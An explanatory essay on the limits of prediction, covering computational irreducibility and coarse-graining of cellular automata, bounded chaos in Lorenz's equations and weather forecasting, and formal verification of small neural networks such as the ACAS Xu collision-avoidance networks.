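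The shortcut works because Rule 90 is additive, meaning that the pattern from several black cells is the exclusive-or of the patterns each cell would produce alone. Israeli and Goldenfeld list eight additive elementary rules, and neither Rule 30 nor Rule 110 is among them.

Wolfram already knew this. *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics* gives the colours of Rule 90 in terms of binomial coefficients, and Wolfram describes procedures that replace a million steps with 20 for two other rules, which his notes identify as Rules 60 and 188. He also found a class of systems that look complex but are reducible, though he "strongly" suspects that such systems are very rare. So Rule 90 doesn't refute his principle, but it shows that a random appearance is poor evidence of irreducibility. Someone who hadn't noticed the cancellation might have failed to find a shortcut for Rule 90, just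 as Wolfram failed to find one for Rule 30.

### Emergence as what only simulation can derive

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses cellular automata to illustrate weak emergence, his term for properties of a whole that we can derive from its parts only by simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi explains the idea with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω its angular frequency, so we can calculate it without adding up the forces over every swing. We have no such formula for the ball in a pinball machine, so we have to play the game or simulate it to find the ball's position. But before trigonometry, the pendulum would also have required simulation, and someone might likewise find a formula for pinball in the future. Bedau needs a reason why nobody ever will, and he appeals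 to computational irreducibility.

If the reason holds, emergence is a fact about the system, not just a sign of the observer's ignorance. In *Explaining Emergence* (2023), Zwirn also values irreducibility because it provides a basis for emergence that doesn't mention an observer. Bedau's definition is still used, for example in Hirsbrunner's *Weak Emergence as Level-Relative Future Indeterminacy* (2026), which connects it with the philosophical idea that the future is indeterminate.

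Another philosopher, Philippe Huneman, adds the condition that, in the interesting cases, the behaviour is unpredictable at the level of the parts but shows stable regularities at a larger scale.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

Wolfram (1986) had similarly observed in *Approaches to complexity engineering* that it is often impossible to predict a complex system in detail, but that the system as a whole may still show definite and robust behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld made this observation testable on every elementary rule.

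Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and uses a map P to turn each block into one new cell. P must discard something, so at least two different blocks become the same new cell. Let f be one step of the original rule and g one step of some rule for the new cells. The coarse-graining succeeds if, for every starting row a,

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).

The left side runs the original rule for N steps and then shrinks the result with P. The right side shrinks the starting row with P and then runs the new rule for one step. If the two sides agree for every starting row, they also agree after any number of further steps. The new rule's predictions are therefore exact, though it predicts less than the original.

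For example, suppose the cells of Rule 146, a class 3 rule, are grouped into blocks of three, and P makes a new cell black if all three cells in a block are black and white otherwise. The new cells then follow Rule 128, a simple class 1 rule under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. By its table, Rule 146 produces three adjacent black cells only from five adjacent black cells, which require seven a step earlier, which in turn require nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

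This coarse-graining discards a lot of information. It turns seven of the eight possible blocks white, although replacing one of those seven with another can change the later course of Rule 146 over an unlimited distance and time. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the discarded information relevant because the detailed future depends on it, whereas the effects of irrelevant information die out after a few steps. Merging only blocks that differ in irrelevant ways preserves Rule 146's long-run behaviour, but reduces 64 six-cell blocks only to 62 states. The version with Rule 128 establishes only that large black regions shrink at a constant rate wherever they touch white ones.

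Rule 184 has a more obviously useful coarse-graining. If black cells are cars and white cells are empty road, the rule moves each car one place to the right whenever that place is free. Counting the cars in each two-cell block gives three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They suspect that these rules can be coarse-grained and their computers were too slow to find out how, but they don't know.

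The total of 240 includes some very modest successes. For Rule 110, six-cell blocks reduced 64 states to 63, and twelve-cell blocks removed 1,131 of 4,096 states. All the lost information was irrelevant, so the coarse versions are as complex as the original. Another coarse-graining of Rule 110 leads to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. It works because Rule 110 can never produce some patterns, such as white, black, white, black, white. If P turns that pattern into a black cell and all other five-cell blocks into white cells, the new row is always white after the first step.

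*Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) overstates this result by reporting that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained. The statement that the five-cell pattern will not appear gives almost no information as a forecast, but it is a worst-case guarantee for a universal system. Anyone can prove it by checking 128 cases, because five cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and it then holds for every starting row and at every later step.

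Israeli and Goldenfeld found a richer example in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. The design leaves part of the rule unspecified, so they had cells keep their colour in those cases. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gives an automaton with four colours, in which no cell ever changes colour. The four colours represent three kinds of persistent structure, and everything else is lost.

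### From exact to approximate prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility cannot support Bedau's definition, because it rules out prediction only if prediction is held to impossibly high standards. He objects that Wolfram never makes clear what "as many steps" means, so he tests several readings. However, Tabatabaei Ghomi leaves out the word "almost" when he quotes the definition.

If irreducibility is a case of the halting problem, it rules out only a method that works for every starting row. As with Rice's theorem, a scientist may still find a method for a particular process.

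Rudy Rucker seems to take an irreducible process to be one without a closed formula. Tabatabaei Ghomi responds with the example of a bacterial colony that starts from a single cell and doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time performs 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n, while another program doubles the total n times. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 additions against 20 doublings. Even if nobody could find the formula 2^n, the second program would still predict the output of the first.

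Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye define irreducibility by how fast the running time grows. Their definition requires that no other method have a lower order of growth, and that every other method pass through close approximations of the same intermediate results. But the order of growth ignores constant factors and describes only the long run. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's comparisons, a program with exponential running time is faster than one with linear running time until about the tenth generation. So the definition rules out faster prediction only as the number of steps grows without limit. A defender could reply that saving a constant factor is just simulating faster, which Wolfram's "almost" seems to allow.

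Huneman and others have suggested that a process is irreducible if predicting its outcome is NP-hard. But for many practical NP-hard problems, such as seating wedding guests so that friends share a table, fast methods find answers that are good enough, so irreducibility in this sense rules out only exact prediction.

Scientists measure the success of predictions by degree rather than demanding such perfection. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. Suppose two people each forecast rain on six of ten days and no rain on the other four, and it rains on all ten. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66.

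If Bedau calls a system emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly, every physical system is emergent and the term is useless. Irreducibility doesn't establish that a system is emergent in the stricter sense that nobody can predict it well. Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure them by how much simulation a derivation requires. But Hovda found that this amount depends on the formal language and on how one counts the steps, so the measure partly reflects arbitrary choices.

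*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* uses a different scale, based on computational effort. In an irreducible process, the effort required for two successive stretches of computation equals the sum of the effort required for each, and reducibility measures the departure from that sum. This scale has degrees of effort but not the degrees of accuracy that Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument depends on.

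Later writers still disagree about irreducibility. Zwirn continues to defend it as an objective basis for emergence, but *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading and attributes irreducibility to a failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas law pV = nRT. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) still describes the nature of emergence as unresolved.

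### When the coarse picture misses the question

The gas law is useful because pressure and temperature happen to be what people want to know. A defender of irreducibility can answer that, in general, nothing guarantees that a simplified description will cover the quantities people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which maps are valid and that an observer can choose only among those. The map from Rule 110 to Rule 0 can be used to determine whether one five-cell pattern will reappear, but not whether a moving structure will ever reach a certain cell.

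*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that grouping a system's states and then running the grouped version does not always give the same result as running the system and then grouping. A forecast made with such a grouping can drift away from the real system. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore goes too far in stating that coarse-graining removes irreducibility, however irreducibility is defined. Israeli and Goldenfeld found useful coarse-grained versions of Rule 110, but these are no simpler in the long run than the rule itself, and they found none for Rule 30.

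Some questions also have no approximate answer. A forecast of 14.5°C is nearly right if the temperature turns out to be 14°C, but a prediction that a program will open a safe is either right or wrong. Knowing the probability that it will open the safe could support a statistical guarantee, but not a guarantee about one particular program.

A suitable map may be hard to find even when one exists. There are 65,534 non-trivial ways to map four-cell blocks to two colours, and more than four billion for five-cell blocks, so Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every map only for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a search that merges two block patterns, then any others that must be merged for consistency. This search will find a map for a given block size if one exists, but it must check a table with 2^(3N) entries for blocks of N cells, or about 69 billion for N = 12.

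Automata are more likely to have a coarse-graining when the blocks are larger. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested 10,000 rules for each combination of block size and number of colours, and found that the share with at least one impossible block pattern approaches 100% as the blocks grow. Every such rule has a coarse-graining to Rule 0, so almost every automaton has some predictable feature at a large enough scale. To exclude these trivial cases, they also tried maps that send half of the patterns to each colour. These maps worked more often for rules with short descriptions, and the rules for large blocks have short descriptions relative to their size. Israeli and Goldenfeld take this as evidence that richer coarse-grainings are common too, but they have not proved it, and a map that exists at some scale may still leave out the feature that someone needs to predict.

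## Lorenz's weather equations: unpredictable paths inside a fixed boundary

A chaotic system's equations may be short and easy to compute, but nobody can measure its starting state exactly, and the error grows until the forecast is worthless. Cellular automata are hard to predict for a different reason, since someone can know the colour of every starting cell and still lack a shortcut to the result. The standard example of a chaotic system is a set of three equations by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

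### The equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, considered a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. If the temperature difference is large enough, warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks and the layer turns over in rolls. He reduced the equations for this motion to three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the strength of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The sign of x gives the direction the rolls turn. The number 28 represents the strength of the heating, while 10 and 8/3 depend on the fluid and the shape of the rolls. Lorenz didn't offer the equations as a model of the weather, and he warned that with so few variables they would not even resemble the fluid when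 convection is strong.

The equations have three steady states: the fluid at rest, at (0, 0, 0), and steady circulation in either direction, at about (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27). All three are unstable at this level of heating. Lorenz started a computer run near the state of rest and advanced it in steps of 0.01 time units. The path circled one of the two circulating states in widening loops until about step 1,650. It then crossed between the two at seemingly irregular intervals, after one circuit or several.

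### How fast an error grows

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which the gap between two neighbouring paths grows. A small initial gap d becomes about d·e^(λt) after time t, until it is no longer small. For Lorenz's equations, numerical estimates put λ at about 0.906. An error of one millionth therefore reaches size 1 after

ln(1,000,000) / 0.906 ≈ 15.2 time units.

In Lorenz's run, a circuit took about 0.72 time units on average, so this is roughly 21 circuits. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ln(1,000) / 0.906 ≈ 7.6 time units, and the next thousandfold improvement adds the same again. Forecasting 100 time units ahead would require a starting error below 10^−39.

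Lorenz found a simple model of this growth. The highest value of z on one circuit almost determines the highest value on the next, and he idealized the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number M is below ½, the next number is 2M; if it is above ½, the next is 2 − 2M. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392 and 0.784. The gap doubles with each step, and after eight steps the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.544.

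He also proved that this kind of instability is unavoidable for a large class of paths, those that keep returning arbitrarily close to places they have visited before but never settle into repetition. If such a path were stable, it would follow its earlier course closely after each return, and so would more or less repeat itself forever. The proof assumes that all paths eventually stay within some finite region, so Lorenz derived the unpredictability partly from the boundary.

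### Why no path escapes

The proof that such a region exists uses the function V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², which is the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Its rate of change along a path is

dV/dt = 20x(y − x) + 2y(28x − y − xz) + 2(z − 38)(xy − (8/3)z).

The two terms in xyz cancel. The terms in xy have the coefficients 20, 56 and −76, so they cancel as well, which is the reason for choosing 38. What remains is

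dV/dt = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)(z − 19)² + 5776/3.

This is negative outside the ellipsoid on which the three squared terms add up to 5776/3. The ellipsoid is centred on (0, 0, 19) and extends from its centre about 9.8 units along x, 31 along y and 19 along z. While a path is outside the ellipsoid, it gets closer to (0, 0, 38).

Inside the ellipsoid, a path's distance from (0, 0, 38) may grow, so a ball centered at that point has to contain the whole ellipsoid to keep paths from leaving. The farthest points of the ellipsoid from the center of the ball are about (0, ±24.8, 7.6), at a distance of 152/√15, or roughly 39.2. A path inside the ball of that radius can never leave it.

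It remains to show that paths from outside arrive. With R² = 23104/15, the square of this radius, the same rate of change can also be written as

dV/dt = −2(V − R²) − 18x² − (10/3)(z − 7.6)².

The last two terms are never positive, so the excess of V over R² shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t). A path that starts 1,000 units from the centre comes within 39.3 units after at most 6.2 time units and stays there. The same reasoning applies to every starting point and requires no measurements.

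Röbenack, Voßwinkel and Richter (2017), in *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems*, confirmed by computer algebra that this V gives no smaller radius. Moving the centre down to a height of about 36.1 reduces the radius slightly, to 38.16. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024) reports that a cruder, general formula gives a much larger radius of 101.33 for the same equations, although an optimized calculation recovers 39.25.

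Much sharper bounds are possible for a particular quantity, such as the largest value z can reach in the long run. In *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, Goluskin (2018) used a computer to search for the best V among polynomials of a given degree. For a candidate V to prove a bound, certain expressions must never be negative. Checking this exactly is NP-hard in general, so he accepted only sums of squares, which are never negative, like 18x² + (10/3)(z − 7.6)² in the proof above. Any bound proved this way is valid, but the method may miss other valid bounds. Wherever Goluskin could judge the accuracy, his bounds were correct to at least three digits once the degree of V reached four or six.

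### Stability, boundedness and two related properties

The example separates four properties that are easy to confuse.

| Property | Meaning | Lorenz's equations at the standard values |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A small disturbance leads only to a small or fading change | No, neither for the steady states nor for the irregular paths |
| Boundedness | Every path eventually stays within one finite region | Yes |
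| Invariant set | A set of states that a path never leaves once inside | Yes, for example the ball |
| Bounded deviation | The path stays within a stated distance of a reference | Yes if the reference is the point (0, 0, 38), but not usefully if it is a forecast |

Stability and boundedness are independent. Two cars driving at the same steady speed along an endless road follow stable paths, because a one-metre gap between them stays one metre, but their positions are unbounded. Lorenz's paths are bounded but unstable. An invariant set also doesn't have to attract other paths. The state of rest is an invariant set with a single member, since a fluid exactly at rest stays at rest, but nearly every path that starts close to it moves away.

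Whether deviation is bounded depends on what it is measured from and how. Any two paths in the ball are at most 78.5 units apart, so a forecast made from inside it can't be off by more than that. But 78.5 is the width of the whole ball, so the same limit applies to a random guess within it.

In the long run, all paths end up arbitrarily close to a set inside the ball that has no volume. Lorenz showed that any small cloud of starting states loses volume at a constant rate, shrinking by a factor of about 860,000 per time unit at these values. The cloud stretches as it thins, so some of its members move far apart even as its volume shrinks toward zero.

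### The horizon of real forecasts

In the three equations, small errors grow at the same average rate whatever their size, so a more accurate measurement always extends the forecast. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere could be harder to predict because it contains eddies of many sizes and errors in the small ones grow faster. In a hypothetical example, an error takes a day to spread from eddies 100 km wide to those 200 km wide, half a day from 50 to 100 km, a quarter of a day from 25 to 50 km, and so on. The times add up to less than two days, however small the eddy in which the error began. Better measurements could then extend forecasts only up to a fixed limit.

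The usual estimate for this horizon is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. Later experiments with better models gave limits of around 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. These limits are estimates from simulations, and no theorem about the atmosphere establishes them.

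Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from past weather records. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. For a subset of 61 cases computed with more precise arithmetic, the adjusted forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

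Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the outcome to adjust the starting state. The adjustments may also compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting the record of the weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the improvement carries over, but much of it seems specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim conclude that good starting states for month-long forecasts exist, but leave open whether anyone can find them in advance.

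They also suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, since GraphCast lacks the very rapid growth of tiny errors that physical models show. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: the networks learn from coarse-grained data that omits small, fast motions. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network that saw only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times too slowly. Networks given the complete data reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

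Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. It has four versions, which forecast 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. As the step became shorter, small errors grew more like they do in physical models, and the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is less conclusive because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version and produced too much small-scale variation. But together with the results from the artificial system, it suggests that a network can forecast well because it has learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. If so, the slow growth of errors in GraphCast is only weak evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is.

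### Averages that outlast the forecast

Climate consists of the averages and frequencies of weather over many years. A forecaster in Norway cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but can say that July will be warmer than January. The day's weather depends on details of the atmosphere's present state that soon become impossible to trace, while the difference between the months depends on sunlight, which astronomers can calculate. Lorenz noted that turbulent fluids also often have regular statistics despite their irregular details.

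For Lorenz's equations, boundedness alone is enough to relate the averages of xy and z. Once a path is inside the ball, its values of z at any two times differ by at most 78.5, so the average of dz/dt over 1,000 time units is less than 0.08 in size. The third equation sets dz/dt equal to xy − (8/3)z, so the average of xy over that period is within 0.08 of 8/3 times the average of z, whichever path the system takes.

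A bound does not guarantee the same averages for every starting point. One of Goluskin's examples has two separate repeating cycles, and the starting state determines which one a path approaches. Climate forecasts must also predict the effects of changes in heating, such as those caused by greenhouse gases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that networks trained on coarse-grained climate simulations closely reproduce key statistics of those simulations, but that some simplified models with missing variables fail to reproduce the response to a change in forcing. A model that matches past averages may therefore still be wrong about the effects of a change in heating.

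### What the boundary is worth

Lorenz's equations show that some facts about a system can be guaranteed even when nobody can predict its exact path. From every starting state, the path eventually enters a fixed region and never leaves it, which is a stronger guarantee than most statistical forecasts offer.

If a device fails when x exceeds 40, the ball guarantees that it will not fail once the path has settled inside. Engineers use invariant sets in this way. But the ball can't be used to predict which way the fluid will be turning at time 50, because it contains states with both directions of circulation. Similarly, a weather forecast of a temperature between −100°C and 70°C would be safe, but the range is too wide to be useful.

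Simulations can show how loose a bound is but can't replace it. *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (2026) proves a bound of 50.94 for a related system with four variables, while the largest value in 1,000 simulated runs was 42.34. Someone who needs the value to stay below 45 cannot tell from these figures whether it always will.

The proof also requires knowing the equations. In a related system with 2xy in place of Lorenz's xy in one equation, the terms in xyz no longer cancel in the simple V, and the proof works only if we give y² twice the weight of z². However, we don't need to know the coefficients exactly. If we know only that the heating lies between 27 and 29, dV/dt gains a term no larger than 2|xy|. The terms −20x² − 2y² outweigh it, so every path still ends up in a ball, though a larger one.

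Nobody has equations of comparable quality for markets or political systems. This makes it hard to prove that these systems stay within a boundary, but it also weakens the argument that chaos makes them unpredictable. Lohse discusses the claim that the fall of the Berlin Wall, set off by an improvised answer at a press conference, shows chaos in society. He objects that the story is not enough, because chaos in the technical sense requires a mathematical model that fits the system and shows sensitivity to arbitrarily small differences. It is often unclear even which variables such a model should contain, and the evidence for chaos in stock markets is disputed.

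## Proving limits on a small neural network's output

The proof that Lorenz's paths stay inside a ball relied on knowing the equations. Anyone who has a neural network's weights, the numbers set in training, can likewise write each output as a long but explicit formula in the inputs. It should therefore be possible to prove that the output stays within some limit for every input in a region. This is difficult because the formula has so many cases.

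### Networks that advise aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together use less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

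An earlier certification effort ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many leave gaps between the tested inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead tried to prove that ten rules hold for every input in a stated region. The table gives seven of these rules. The team also proved the other three, each for one network.

| Rule | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
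|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 for each rule | Proved for all | 11 hours |
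| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The last refutation exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The other 35 were harmless and came from a mistake in the rule being tested. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may favor a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the developers judged this acceptable.

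### Why each ReLU splits the problem in two

A unit in these networks adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the total, z. If z is positive, the unit is active and passes z on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could quickly determine whether any input breaks the rule.

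Different inputs in the region may activate different units, so we don't know in advance which units will be active. We could try every combination of active and inactive units, but each unit doubles the number of linear problems to solve. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which would mean 2^300 problems, or about 10^90.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, postpones the splitting. It begins with trial values that may violate some constraints, including the link between a ReLU's input and its output, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tracks the range of each value, and a ReLU whose input can only be positive needs no split. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The 41 proofs of the first rule took about 37,000 splits per network on average.

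### Why the general problem is hard

The number 2^300 shows only that one method is slow. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem of determining whether any input to a given ReLU network breaks a given rule made of linear constraints is NP-complete. Running the network is enough to check a proposed input, but finding one that breaks the rule is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". No known method solves 3-SAT quickly for every list.

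The proof turns a list of clauses into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the example clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies them all. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output always stays below a limit would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

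A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to ½ would give every clause the value 1. The construction therefore needs extra outputs that rule out such inputs. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this purpose does not exclude ½. Replacing it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) repairs the proof, because between 0 and 1 this expression equals zero only at the two ends.

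Like Rice's theorem, NP-completeness concerns methods that must handle every case. It doesn't determine how long any particular network takes to check, and whole families of networks can still be easy to check. For example, there are fast verification algorithms designed for two-level lattice networks.

### What the solvers can settle now

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Two of these tools, Vibecheck and PyRAT, took at most six seconds per question on the first 55 questions in the published timings. In 2017, proving the first rule took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Some of the speedup comes from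 faster hardware, including graphics processors.

The field has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner's results on five sets show how much the methods can do.

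| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers (image classifiers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

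The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGGNet16 questions allow changes to an image that range from a single pixel to all of them, and a small enough change leaves most ReLUs fixed as active or inactive. Vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. A program called ReluSplitter even makes a network harder to verify while keeping its outputs exactly the same, by rewriting it to have more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

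Other things being equal, larger networks are often harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 images each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. In one training setting, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images left unresolved rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. In another setting, which allowed changes four times as large, widening made almost no difference to that share.

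The tools' answers can be wrong. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is usually only as reliable as the tool that produced it. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. The designers of that set had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples, so the set is unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT was penalised for ten answers on other sets. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. In the main track, Vibecheck came second with no penalties, even though its developers had an AI coding tool write it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

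Many verification methods also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer rounds every result. An output proved to stay just within the limit may therefore cross it when the network runs.

### A bound that is true but too wide

The fastest tools avoid most splits through bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

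h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = h1 − h2.

Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and h1 and h2 also lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0.8 − 1.2 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.8, so the method certifies that y lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

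This bound is correct, but y never gets that far from zero. Since both ReLUs are active, y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. y could reach 0.4 only if h1 were 1.2, which requires x1 = 1.1, and h2 were 0.8, which requires x1 = 0.9. Bound propagation allows this combination because it treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently.

The loose bound is enough to prove that y stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that it stays between −0.3 and 0.3, although that is also true. Splitting the range of x1 at 1.0 makes the second proof possible, because h1 and h2 vary by only 0.3 in each half, which keeps y between −0.3 and 0.3. Strong tools combine bounds with splitting. They also replace plain ranges with linear formulas, which in this example would give y = −2·x2 exactly. If a ReLU could be either active or inactive, no single linear formula is exact, so the bounds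 become somewhat loose again. On the ACAS Xu questions, a deliberately simple tool that used such formulas without splitting found only 54 of the 139 proofs.

The certified range gets looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose ten layers each replace the pair (x1, x2) with (x1 − x2, x1 + x2), with constants added to keep every ReLU active. Each layer doubles the width of the certified range, so after ten layers it is 1,024 times as wide as the original. The true range is only 32 times as wide, because each layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2.

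### Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

One form of bounded deviation guarantee limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if changing each input number by at most δ never changes the advisory. At one test point, they used Reluplex to prove this for δ = 0.025 and to find a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. A guarantee for all inputs requires comparing two copies of the network, and they managed this only for small networks.

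A Lipschitz bound gives such a guarantee for every pair of inputs with a single number L:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. A ReLU never moves two values farther apart, so only the weights can stretch distances. If ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a layer's weights W can stretch a distance, then

L ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖Wk‖

for a network with k layers of weights.

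In the two-input network, each of the two layers has a factor of √2, so L is at most 2. At the centre of the region, where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is 0. The corners are 0.141 away, so y must stay between −0.283 and 0.283. This range is narrower than the ±0.4 from bound propagation but wider than the true range of ±0.2.

The product can be far too large for a deep network because it is calculated as if every layer stretches the same direction as the one before. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they never increase a distance, but their factors multiply to 4. For ten such pairs, the product is 4^10, or more than a million, although the true value of L is 1. Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, but this tends to make the network less accurate.

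Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers. It replaces a classifier f with a new classifier g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that f gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each input number. If f returns the leading class with probability p, which must be more than ½, then g gives the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

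R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A change of length r can lower the probability of the leading class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, and this stays above ½ as long as r is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius grows only to about 1.9. Because p is estimated, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to g, not to the original classifier.

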